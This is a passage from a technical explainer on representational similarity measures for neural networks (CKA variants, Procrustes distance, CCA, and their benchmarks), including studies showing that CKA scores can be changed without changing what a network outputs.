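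The finding about neighbours also needs qualifying, because the overlap depends on sample size. *From Plato to Aristotle* measured neighbour overlap between vision and language models on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. As the set grew, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are much closer together, which makes the test stricter. The chance level fell by a larger factor, from 0.039 to 0.0006. The models therefore share far more neighbours than chance would predict, but fewer than one in ten even on the smallest set.

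### One name, several formulas

Two studies can also report different CKA scores for the same activations because their software implements different versions of CKA. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined five code repositories and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions they found. The versions differed in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC and the form of the final score.

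The four-image layers show how much this matters, even with the linear kernel throughout.

| Version of linear CKA | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard HSIC | 0.69 |
| HSIC from the centred Gram matrices without their diagonals | 0.55 |
| Unbiased HSIC | 0.50 |
| Angle whose cosine is the standard score | 0.80 radians |

A larger angle means the layers are less similar, whereas a larger value of the other three means they are more similar. With thousands of inputs and narrow layers, the three HSIC estimators would give nearly the same score. But Cloos and colleagues found large differences between versions on artificial datasets with 40 inputs and 20 neurons, and no simple rescaling converted one version's scores into another's.

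A study that uses CKA should therefore report:

- which inputs it used, how many, and whether the result holds on another dataset
- the number of neurons in each layer, and any clipping or normalisation of the activations
- the kernel, the HSIC estimator, the batch size and the form of the final score, preferably with the code
- the score for shuffled inputs, with the same selection of layers as the main result
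- how much the score varies when the inputs are resampled, and the neurons too if they are only a sample.

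## Do the scores track what networks do?

A similarity score describes the geometry of activations, and even a perfectly estimated score may have little to do with behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue that a good measure should be both sensitive and specific. A sensitive measure changes when a representation changes in ways that affect behaviour, and a specific one stays about the same when the changes don't affect behaviour. They tested CKA and the CCA measures against these criteria, alongside orthogonal Procrustes distance, a method from the 1960s that earlier work on neural networks had mostly overlooked.

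### Two warm-up tests

The specificity test assumes that two networks are essentially the same if they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds. BERT is an early transformer language model, and this version has 12 layers of 768 neurons each. For each pair, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of both models.

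PWCCA gave a larger distance between the layer 7s of two networks with different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. Changing the seed therefore affected PWCCA more than moving from the middle of the network to either end. CKA did better, giving a smaller distance between the two layer 7s than between layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of a single network. Under Procrustes distance, layers of one network differed more than the same layer did across seeds only when they were four or five layers apart.

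To test sensitivity, the researchers deleted principal components from a BERT layer, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a linear probe could still classify film reviews as positive or negative. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance between the full and reduced layers exceeded the distance between networks trained from two different seeds. In the last layer, the probe started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

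| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's poor result follows from how it weights components. The CKA between a layer and a copy with some components deleted is √(A/B), where A is the sum of the squared variances of the remaining components and B is the same sum over all the original components. In the earlier example, one component holds 60% of the layer's variance and 40 others hold 1% each. Deleting all 40 small components leaves CKA at √(0.36/0.364), or about 0.99.

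PWCCA puts different seeds far apart, which raises its threshold for detection and makes its result more impressive. But the result depends on putting the full layer first. Every direction in the reduced layer has a perfect match in the full one, so with the reduced layer first, PWCCA would be 1 no matter how many components were missing.

### Turning the test into a number

Both warm-ups rely on intuitions about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues replaced these with a measured behaviour f, such as the accuracy of a probe. To score a distance measure d, they used this procedure:

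1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some way, such as by seed, layer or number of deleted components.
2. Measure f for each representation, and take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, A.
3. For every representation B, compute the gap in behaviour, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance, d(A, B).
4. Compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose the reference has 80% accuracy and three other representations have 78%, 75% and 63%, so the gaps are 2, 5 and 17 points. If their distances from the reference are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the last two are in the wrong order. Spearman's rank correlation is then 0.5, and Kendall's, which is based on how many pairs are in the right order, is 0.33.

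The reference is the most accurate representation because inaccurate networks can fail in different ways. Two of them might have equal accuracy but very different representations, which would make a good measure look bad.

Even an ideal measure wouldn't have a correlation of 1 with f, because it has to account for every difference between two representations and f captures only one. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that did consistently well across many behaviours.

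### What the benchmarks found

The table shows Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where the test treats each layer separately.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe: matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
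| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
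| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The probe results for BERT agree with the warm-ups. PWCCA did worst when the layer varied, and CKA did worst when components were missing.

The test with misleading sentence pairs used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading pairs, in which both sentences use the same words but the second doesn't follow from the first. Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary sentences, yet all three measures partly predicted which copies would fail on the misleading pairs.

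CKA did about as well as the other measures in the middle of the network, with a correlation of 0.66 at layer 7. At the last layer its correlation fell to 0.19, while PWCCA's was 0.57. The plain average of the canonical correlations, which gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, did slightly better than PWCCA over the 12 layers, at 0.58. Some of the differences between these networks therefore seem to lie in directions with little variance.

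This result also weakens the specificity warm-up test. PWCCA failed it by scoring networks trained with different seeds as far apart, but such networks can behave very differently. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some of this sensitivity to the seed reflects real differences in function.

There are no PWCCA scores for the image networks because some of their layers had more neurons than there were inputs. The covariance matrix of such a layer has no inverse, so CCA's whitening step fails. Working around this failure wouldn't help, because Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about very wide layers would then apply.

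On the image probes, CKA and Procrustes were practically tied. CKA was slightly ahead by Spearman's correlation and Procrustes by Kendall's.

The scores barely predicted how much networks differed in accuracy on corrupted images. The researchers trained 100 copies of ResNet-14 from different seeds and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. The average Spearman correlation was 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.057 for CKA, and the average Kendall correlation was 0.041 and 0.038, respectively. (The paper's summary table swaps two of these numbers, but its appendix lists them correctly.) For Procrustes, the correlation ranged from 0.17 for one kind of noise to −0.23 for changes in contrast, where networks further from the reference tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

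The highest correlations in the table all come from drastic changes, such as moving to another layer or deleting most of the components. For finished networks that differed only in their seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.57. These lower correlations are more relevant because comparing finished networks is one of the main uses of these measures.

Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the weakest results. The networks' accuracies varied less on those tests than on the misleading sentence pairs, and differences from pretraining and fine-tuning may be harder to measure when they occur together. The team published these tests as a challenge set for future measures.

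### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Procrustes came first or second in every row of the table, but its average lead on the six language tests was small. It averaged 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

Let X and Y be two centred representations with one row per input. If they have different widths, add columns of zeros to the narrower one. The squared orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection Q of Y:

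d² = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖²

Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the diagonal entries of XᵀYQ, and only this last part depends on Q. Write the singular value decomposition of XᵀY as UΣVᵀ. The sum of the diagonal entries is then the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of VᵀQU. That matrix is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. Choosing Q = VUᵀ makes all the diagonal entries exactly 1, which gives

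d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and XᵀY is the matrix of inner products between the neurons of X and those of Y. Ding and colleagues store neurons as rows, so their version should contain ABᵀ, but the paper has AᵀB, apparently by mistake.

They also scale each representation so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. The squared distance is then 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, which runs from 0 for identical shapes to 2 for layers with nothing in common. For the four-image layers, the singular values of XᵀY are 11.3 and 5.7 before scaling. Their sum divided by the product of the two norms is 0.87, so the squared distance is 0.27.

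In toy pair A, each pattern has standard deviation 10 in one layer and 1 in the other, so it contributes 10 to the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is 20 and each layer has a total variance of 101. The squared distance is therefore 2 − 2 × 20/101, or 1.60. In pair B, only the shared direction contributes, so the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 100/109, or 0.17.

The scaled nuclear norm is itself a similarity between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to compare with the other measures.

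| Measure | Pair A | Pair B | Weight of a direction with variance 100, relative to one with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Procrustes (scaled nuclear norm) | 0.20 | 0.92 | 100 |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | 0.999 | 10,000 |

The weights come from the singular values of XᵀY. CKA sums their squares, whereas Procrustes sums the values, so a shared direction with variance λ in both layers contributes λ² to CKA and λ to Procrustes. Linear regression also weights directions by their variance, but it gives pair A a score of 1 because it can rescale the neurons it predicts from, while Procrustes can only rotate them.

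This middle position would explain the results on deleted components. For a layer and its reduced copy, the scaled nuclear norm is the square root of the fraction of variance that remains. Deleting the 40 small components in the earlier example lowers it to √0.6, or 0.77, while CKA is still 0.99.

Ding and colleagues describe the same difference for two layers whose principal components are the same but explain different amounts of variance. The CCA distance between these layers is zero, whereas the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between their singular values.

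### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Many similarity measures are not distances in the mathematical sense. A distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from X to Y through Z can't be shorter than going directly. Clustering methods often depend on this because it guarantees that two networks close to a third are also fairly close to each other.

One minus the mean canonical correlation violates the triangle inequality. Suppose three layers, X, Y and Z, have one neuron each. X and Y both correlate with Z at 0.87 but with each other at only 0.5. The distances from X to Z and from Z to Y are both 0.13, which add up to less than the distance of 0.5 from X to Y. Taking the arccosine of each correlation fixes the problem, because the distances become angles of 30, 30 and 60 degrees.

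*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* gives a general recipe for true distances. The recipe is to choose a set of permitted transformations, apply the one that brings Y closest to X, and measure the remaining difference as a length or an angle. The result obeys the triangle inequality if the transformations preserve distances, can be undone, and can be combined without leaving the set. Rotations and reflections meet these conditions, and so do reorderings of the neurons. Procrustes distance is therefore a true distance, but its square is not, so the distances for toy pairs A and B would be 1.27 and 0.41.

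CCA also fits the recipe if whitening comes before the rotation. A parameter α controls the amount of whitening. Full whitening (α = 0) gives the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation, and no whitening (α = 1) gives the Procrustes angle.

The paper found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image networks when it used one minus the similarity at α = 1. Switching to the true distance changed how the brain regions clustered.

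*Generalized Shape Metrics* used Procrustes-type distances, which obey the triangle inequality, to place 2,000 image networks with different architectures as points in Euclidean space, then predicted each network's test accuracy from its position. The predictions were moderately good even when the distances came only from the first layer, which has the same design in every network. However, obeying the triangle inequality doesn't in itself make a measure better at tracking behaviour.

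### ReSi and the lack of an overall winner

Ding and colleagues tested five measures. The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, tests 24 on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Its six tests ask whether a measure can do the following:

- predict the difference in accuracy between two networks that differ only in their seed
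- predict how much the outputs of those two networks differ on individual inputs
- group networks by the proportion of random labels in their training data
- group networks by how far they could rely on a shortcut, an artificial feature that gives away the label
- group networks by how heavily the researchers altered the training data to make the networks more robust
- give neighbouring layers higher similarity than distant ones

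Each cell in the table gives the result for BERT, a language model, followed by the result for ResNet-18, an image network. Neighbour overlap here is the number of neighbours that appear in both networks' lists divided by the number that appear in either. The rows on accuracy, outputs and layer order give rank correlations. The other rows measure how well a score separates pairs within a group from pairs across groups, where 1 means perfect separation.

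| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Outputs | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
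| Altered training data | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure was best overall. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap was the best choice for images, although researchers had rarely used it in this form. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, much as in the 2021 benchmarks. The CCA measures generally did worse than those based on alignment, Gram matrices or neighbours.

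Outputs are a better target than accuracy for comparing two networks. Two networks can both be right 94% of the time but make different mistakes, as the deep and wide ResNets did. Comparing their accuracy would then show no difference. In the table, CKA's correlation for BERT rises from −0.06 to 0.48 when it is computed against differences in outputs instead of accuracy.

ReSi tested two variants of Procrustes. The angular version, which obeys the triangle inequality, got exactly the same scores as the ordinary version, because converting one to the other doesn't change the order of the pairs. Leaving out the scaling to unit norm made a large difference, raising the score for detecting random labels in BERT from 0.49 to 0.86. A layer's overall scale therefore carries information for this task, even though ignoring it had seemed the least controversial invariance.

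Small differences in the first two tests mean little, because each correlation comes from only the 45 pairs that ten networks can form. Even if the pairs were independent, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.15. ReSi also mostly uses the final hidden layer, and its largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters, so its rankings may not hold for earlier layers or for today's much larger models.

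### Newer measures and broader behaviour

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tried to improve on these results by comparing several layers at once. They convert each layer's centred Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs, in which steps between similar inputs are more likely. Multiplying the tables for several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. This walk is likely to connect two inputs only if the layers jointly provide a path between them. AD-CKA is the CKA between the combined tables of two networks.

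AD-CKA did better than earlier measures on the challenge set. Its correlation was 0.41 for antonyms, where the previous best was 0.24 for Procrustes, and 0.20 for numerical reasoning, where CKA had 0.12. The new paper labels these as Kendall correlations, but the older measures' values match the Spearman figures from 2021. In ReSi, AD-CKA raised the correlation with accuracy differences to 0.43 for BERT, but its correlation for ResNet-18 was only 0.17, compared with 0.36 for ordinary CKA.

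The best choice of layers also depended on the test. Layers spread across the network worked best for predicting accuracy in language models, and the deepest layers worked best for predicting outputs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more settings to choose from.

The same paper reports that ordinary CKA's correlation with accuracy differences varied widely between architectures. On the same film-review dataset, it was 0.48 for the language model SmolLM2 and −0.06 for BERT. Among image networks, it ranged from 0.36 for ResNet-18 to −0.20 for VGG19.

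Representational similarity correlates much more strongly with behavioural similarity when the networks differ more. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image models on 20 datasets. They trained a linear readout on each model and measured how similar the readouts' predictions and errors were. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with the representational similarity scores.

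| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The 19 models included untrained ones, which behave very differently from trained ones. Procrustes, CKA and RSA also best separated trained from untrained models, so this one contrast could explain much of the table. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only coarse differences between models. Their results are compatible with the near-zero correlations for ResNet-14, where every network had the same design and training.

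Readouts and probes test what a classifier could extract from a layer, which may differ from what the rest of the network uses. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) switched off groups of neurons and recorded the effect on both extractable information and the network's own performance. Every similarity measure they tested tracked the loss of extractable information better than the loss of performance. Procrustes and CKA beat regularised versions of CCA on average, but their advantage shrank when the target was performance. The high correlations with probe accuracy in the 2021 benchmarks may therefore overstate how well the measures track what networks do.

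### Does the ranking depend on the behaviours chosen?

Which measure does best clearly depends on the choice of tests, even within the 2021 results. CKA has the highest average (0.89) on the two BERT tests that varied the layer, while PWCCA has the highest (0.72) on the tests with deleted components and misleading sentences. Procrustes comes first only when all six language tests count equally, and there is no particular reason to weight them that way. Ding and colleagues accept that they covered only a handful of behaviours and call for many more benchmarks.

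*Measuring the Measures* (2025) judges similarity measures by how well they separate families of image models, such as convolutional networks and transformers, rather than by how well they track behaviour. The choice of standard can change which measure does best. Bo and colleagues found that a method that softly pairs individual neurons was best at separating architectures, while Procrustes was best at separating trained models from untrained ones. Most of their behavioural measures barely separated architectures.

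*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combined several measures into one similarity graph, which recovered known groups of models and brain regions better than any single measure. The combined graph helps identify broad groups, but the individual measures are still needed to show which properties the members of a group share.

More fundamentally, behaviour may be the wrong standard for judging these measures. Klabunde and colleagues warn in their survey that functional and representational similarity can't generally be expected to correlate. Networks that behave alike can have different representations, so a measure may be correct when it reports a large distance between two of them. That result would still count as an error in the rank correlation test.

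This makes low correlations hard to interpret, since either the measure or the assumption behind the test could be wrong. CKA's failure on deleted components is easier to interpret, because the probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, so the representation had certainly changed. The change measured by CKA was still smaller than the difference between two seeds.

Defining the distance between two networks as the difference in their behaviour would avoid this problem, but Ding and colleagues argue that a small set of probes would miss differences nobody had thought to test. The fine-tuned BERT models, for example, behaved alike on ordinary sentences but very differently on misleading ones. When the behaviour of interest is known, measuring it directly is more reliable than using any of these scores. A similarity measure is most useful for finding differences that no existing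 test covers, but benchmarks built from known behaviours give the least assurance that it works in those cases.

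## Changing CKA without changing what the network does

A network's CKA scores can change drastically while its outputs stay almost the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for one simple kind of change, then chose CKA heatmaps and trained networks to produce them. They focused on linear CKA, the version most researchers use.

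### Moving part of the data

Take a centred layer X and split its inputs into two groups. Leave the first group in place and move every input in the second by the same distance c in the same direction. The distances within each group don't change. Davari and colleagues proved that as c grows, the CKA between the old layer and the new one approaches

f/(1 − f) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √D

- f is the fraction of inputs left in place.
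- ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² is a norm ratio. It divides the squared length of the mean activation vector of the inputs left in place by the average squared length over all inputs.
- D is the participation ratio, another name for the layer's effective dimension.

The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula, so any direction will do.

When c is large, the shift accounts for nearly all the variance in the new layer. The layer effectively has a single principal component, whose value depends only on which group an input belongs to. The product of the first two factors in the formula is the fraction of the original variance due to the difference between the two groups' means. An arbitrary split gives the groups nearly equal means, so this fraction and CKA are both close to zero.

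Suppose only one image in the four-image layer moves. After centring, this is the same as moving the other three in the opposite direction, so f is 1/4. CKA approaches 1/3 × 2/6 × √1.38, or 0.13, if the dog moves, but 0.65 if the lorry moves, because the lorry was already far from the average of the others.

With more inputs, the limit for a single outlier is much lower. If a layer has 10,000 inputs, a norm ratio of 1 and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × √25, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points keep exactly the same arrangement.

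The limit doesn't show how far the inputs have to move. This is easy to calculate if the groups start with the same mean and the shift is at right angles to all the existing variation:

CKA = 1/√(1 + D × g²(1 − g)² × (c/r)⁴)

Here g is the fraction of inputs that move and r is the typical (root-mean-square) length of an activation vector. With D = 25, CKA falls to 0.5 at these distances:

| Fraction of inputs moved | Distance moved, as a multiple of r |
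|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 |

A single outlier therefore has to be extreme to change CKA much. A small group of inputs whose representations all shift in the same direction is a more realistic problem.

### The same classifier with the same margins

The shift can also leave a classifier's decisions unchanged. A linear classifier for two classes computes a weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Moving one class by c in direction v adds c⟨w, v⟩ to its sums, which is zero if v is perpendicular to w. Every input then stays at the same distance from the decision boundary, so the classifier still separates the classes with the same margin (the gap between the boundary and the nearest inputs).

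For example, a classifier that uses only neuron 1 of the four-image layer separates the animals, at 3 and 1, from the vehicles, at −1 and −3. Moving both vehicles along neuron 2 doesn't change the classifier's output. CKA falls, but only to 0.78, because the split between animals and vehicles already accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Pushing two classes apart brings CKA close to zero only if the difference between them was originally a small part of the variance.

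A following layer can be unaffected by the shift for the same reason. It computes σ(XW + b), so the shift changes each neuron's input to σ by c times the inner product of v with that neuron's weights. If v is at right angles to the weights of every neuron in that layer, the outputs of that layer and all later layers stay the same.

If the next layer is narrower, there is always a direction in which shifting the activations doesn't affect it. A layer of 512 neurons that feeds ten output scores has at least 502 independent directions that don't affect the outputs. But if the next layer is equally wide and its weight vectors are independent, a shift in any direction changes the input to at least one of its neurons. In a residual network, the shortcut also carries the shift forward, so the later layers would have to be insensitive to it too. The assumption that such a direction exists is therefore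 most plausible just before the output.

### Tests on cubes and photographs

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes with sides of length 1. The cubes' centres were 1.1 apart along one axis, so a flat boundary separated the two sets of points. Then they moved one cube in a random direction and compared the old and new arrangements.

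Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, consistent with the theorem's limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. By the same mathematics, CKA falls to about half once the cube has moved by 5, even though two points in the same cube are typically 13 apart.

Davari and colleagues then took a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded its activations for 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output. Linear classifiers fitted to these activations were right about 91% of the time. When they moved the activations of one class in a direction that didn't cross the classifiers' boundaries, CKA quickly dropped to about zero, while the same classifiers stayed over 90% accurate. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances.

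### How far RBF kernels resist

An RBF kernel limits the effect of a single outlier because every similarity lies between 0 and 1. As an input's representation moves far from the others, its similarities to them approach 0, whereas its entries in a linear Gram matrix grow without limit.

*Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) relates the difference between RBF CKA and linear CKA to a layer's eccentricity, the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the median distance. The two behave alike when the bandwidth, in units of the median distance, is much larger than the eccentricity, and their difference shrinks with the square of the ratio of eccentricity to bandwidth. An outlier raises the eccentricity, so RBF CKA needs a larger bandwidth to behave like linear CKA.

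Moving a large group of points can lower RBF CKA sharply because it changes a large share of the Gram matrix. In the test with two cubes, RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth equaled the median distance. It kept its original value only when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median.

This resistance probably means little. In a cube with 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are about the same distance apart, so at the small bandwidth each point counts as similar only to itself. Any two layers then have a CKA close to 1.

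Small bandwidths have other drawbacks. CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 did worse than linear CKA in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that scores at this bandwidth needed about 30,000 images to stabilise, while other versions of CKA needed 10,000.

*Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) also raises a theoretical objection. It shows that with densely sampled inputs and a very small bandwidth, RBF CKA compares how the two networks stretch small changes in the input. Even then, the score can be paradoxical in constructed cases.

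### High scores for unlike early layers

CKA can also be high when networks differ in important ways. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer network: one trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, one trained with random labels and one left untrained. In the early layers, the network trained on true labels had fairly high CKA with both of the others, whether or not the networks shared a random seed. But the filters in the first two layers looked completely different, and linear probes showed that the features were not equally useful for classification.

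The appearance of the filters is weak evidence against CKA. Rotating filters into new combinations can make them look very different without changing the Gram matrix of their outputs before the nonlinear function. Much of the similarity between early layers may also come from the images. The probe results are more convincing, because they show that layers with high CKA can differ in how easily a classifier can use them. As Davari and colleagues point out, this experiment doesn't depend on their theorem.

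### Choosing the heatmap in advance

The most striking experiment started with a trained network and a target heatmap. Davari and colleagues continued training the network with an objective that had two parts. The first kept its outputs close to the original ones. The second was

sum over all pairs of layers of ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

where Mᵢⱼ is the CKA between layers i and j, and Tᵢⱼ is its target. The weight on this second part fell whenever validation accuracy dropped by more than a set amount, and otherwise rose. Training lasted 30 epochs for the convolutional network, and the researchers then checked the heatmap and the accuracy on test images.

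They tried to make the first and last layers similar, to make all layers similar, and to make all layers dissimilar. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with RBF bandwidths given as multiples of the median distance.

| Network | Original (%) | First and last similar (%) | All similar (%) | All dissimilar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
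| Convolutional, RBF 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, RBF 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Raising the scores reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 points, but lowering them sometimes reduced it by more, up to 4.2 points. For linear CKA on the convolutional network, the changes also had little effect on accuracy on corrupted images, which averaged 66.0% before and between 65.5% and 66.0% afterwards.

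Davari and colleagues also used pictures as targets for the CKA heatmap, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting heatmaps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%.

When the researchers plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made similar, they found that a group of images from one class had moved far from all the others. This is the mechanism in the theorem, and training produced it even though the objective did not specify how to change the scores.

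However, matching outputs don't prove that the hidden layers still work the same way. The extra training adjusted weights throughout the network, so some of the new CKA scores may reflect real internal changes. The experiment shows that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different CKA heatmaps, but not that CKA was wrong about the layers.

### Earlier conclusions about depth and width

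Davari and colleagues also changed wide networks to produce the CKA heatmap of a narrow one. They trained ResNet-34 networks at two, four and five times the standard width, then used the standard network's heatmap as the target.

| Width of ResNet-34 | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| 4× | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| 5× | 93.7 | 93.2 |

The structures typical of wide networks disappeared. In VGG-style networks up to ten times the standard width, the same procedure lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The altered ResNets also resembled the narrow network when the researchers computed CKA on tissue images instead of CIFAR-10, so the change wasn't limited to the kind of images used in training.

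A wide network therefore doesn't need a block structure to be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by penalising the dominant component during training.

Davari and colleagues go too far when they say that the high similarity between their early and late layers contradicts earlier findings. The earlier studies reported what heatmaps look like after ordinary training, and a network trained to have a different heatmap doesn't refute that.

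The experiment shows that a heatmap alone is not enough to support a claim about function, such as that layers are redundant because their square is bright, or that two networks solve a task differently because theirs is dark. Findings that probes or deletion experiments also support are more secure. The comparison of vision transformers with ResNets relies more heavily on heatmaps, although it also included tests of attention and shortcuts.

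### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

Engineered counterexamples don't show how often such cases occur in practice. Davari and colleagues moved the points directly in one set of experiments and trained networks specifically to change the scores in another. They say they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general and that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications. They urge the most caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

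This is a fair defence of a study that compares networks trained by one laboratory with the same procedure. Nobody in such a study is trying to manipulate the heatmap, and a few stray points would not easily explain similar results across many seeds.

But ordinary training sometimes produces outliers. The dominant images behind the block structure are the clearest case. In the example above, moving 1% of the images by about six times the typical length is enough to halve CKA, and the dominant images' projections were orders of magnitude above the median. These networks were large relative to their training data, though, so the problem may be rarer in other networks.

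Similarity can also vary less extremely from one input to another. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) gives each input its own similarity score. In a standard classification task, a few test images had dissimilar representations in separately trained networks. When the researchers altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the altered images scored lower than the rest in pairs of ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Scores for individual inputs can therefore show whether a low overall score comes from a few images or from all of them.

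Noise can lower CKA even without outliers. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong, irrelevant noise to one of them in many other dimensions. CKA is then at most roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 25 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.05. A later layer could ignore the noise completely if its weights were at right angles to the noise.

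### Repaired versions of CKA

The simplest fix is to limit how much any input can contribute. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) do this in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* with a measure called MKA. For each input, they keep only its similarities to its nearest neighbours and scale them so that every row of the table has the same total, even the row for a distant outlier.

When the test was repeated with two separated groups of points, CKA fell as the groups moved apart, even with a smaller bandwidth, while MKA settled at a higher, constant value. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure was much weaker under MKA and disappeared in the later layers.

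MKA also had the best average rank on the image tests that Islam and colleagues ran from the ReSi benchmark. But ordinary CKA clearly did best on the language tests, which used BERT and a related model. Robustness to moving groups evidently doesn't make a measure better at every task.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) compares layers using only the order of distances between inputs. Its triplet similarity index (TSI) is the proportion of triplets of inputs A, B and C for which two layers agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. Unrelated layers score about 0.5 regardless of their width or the number of inputs, as long as ties are rare.

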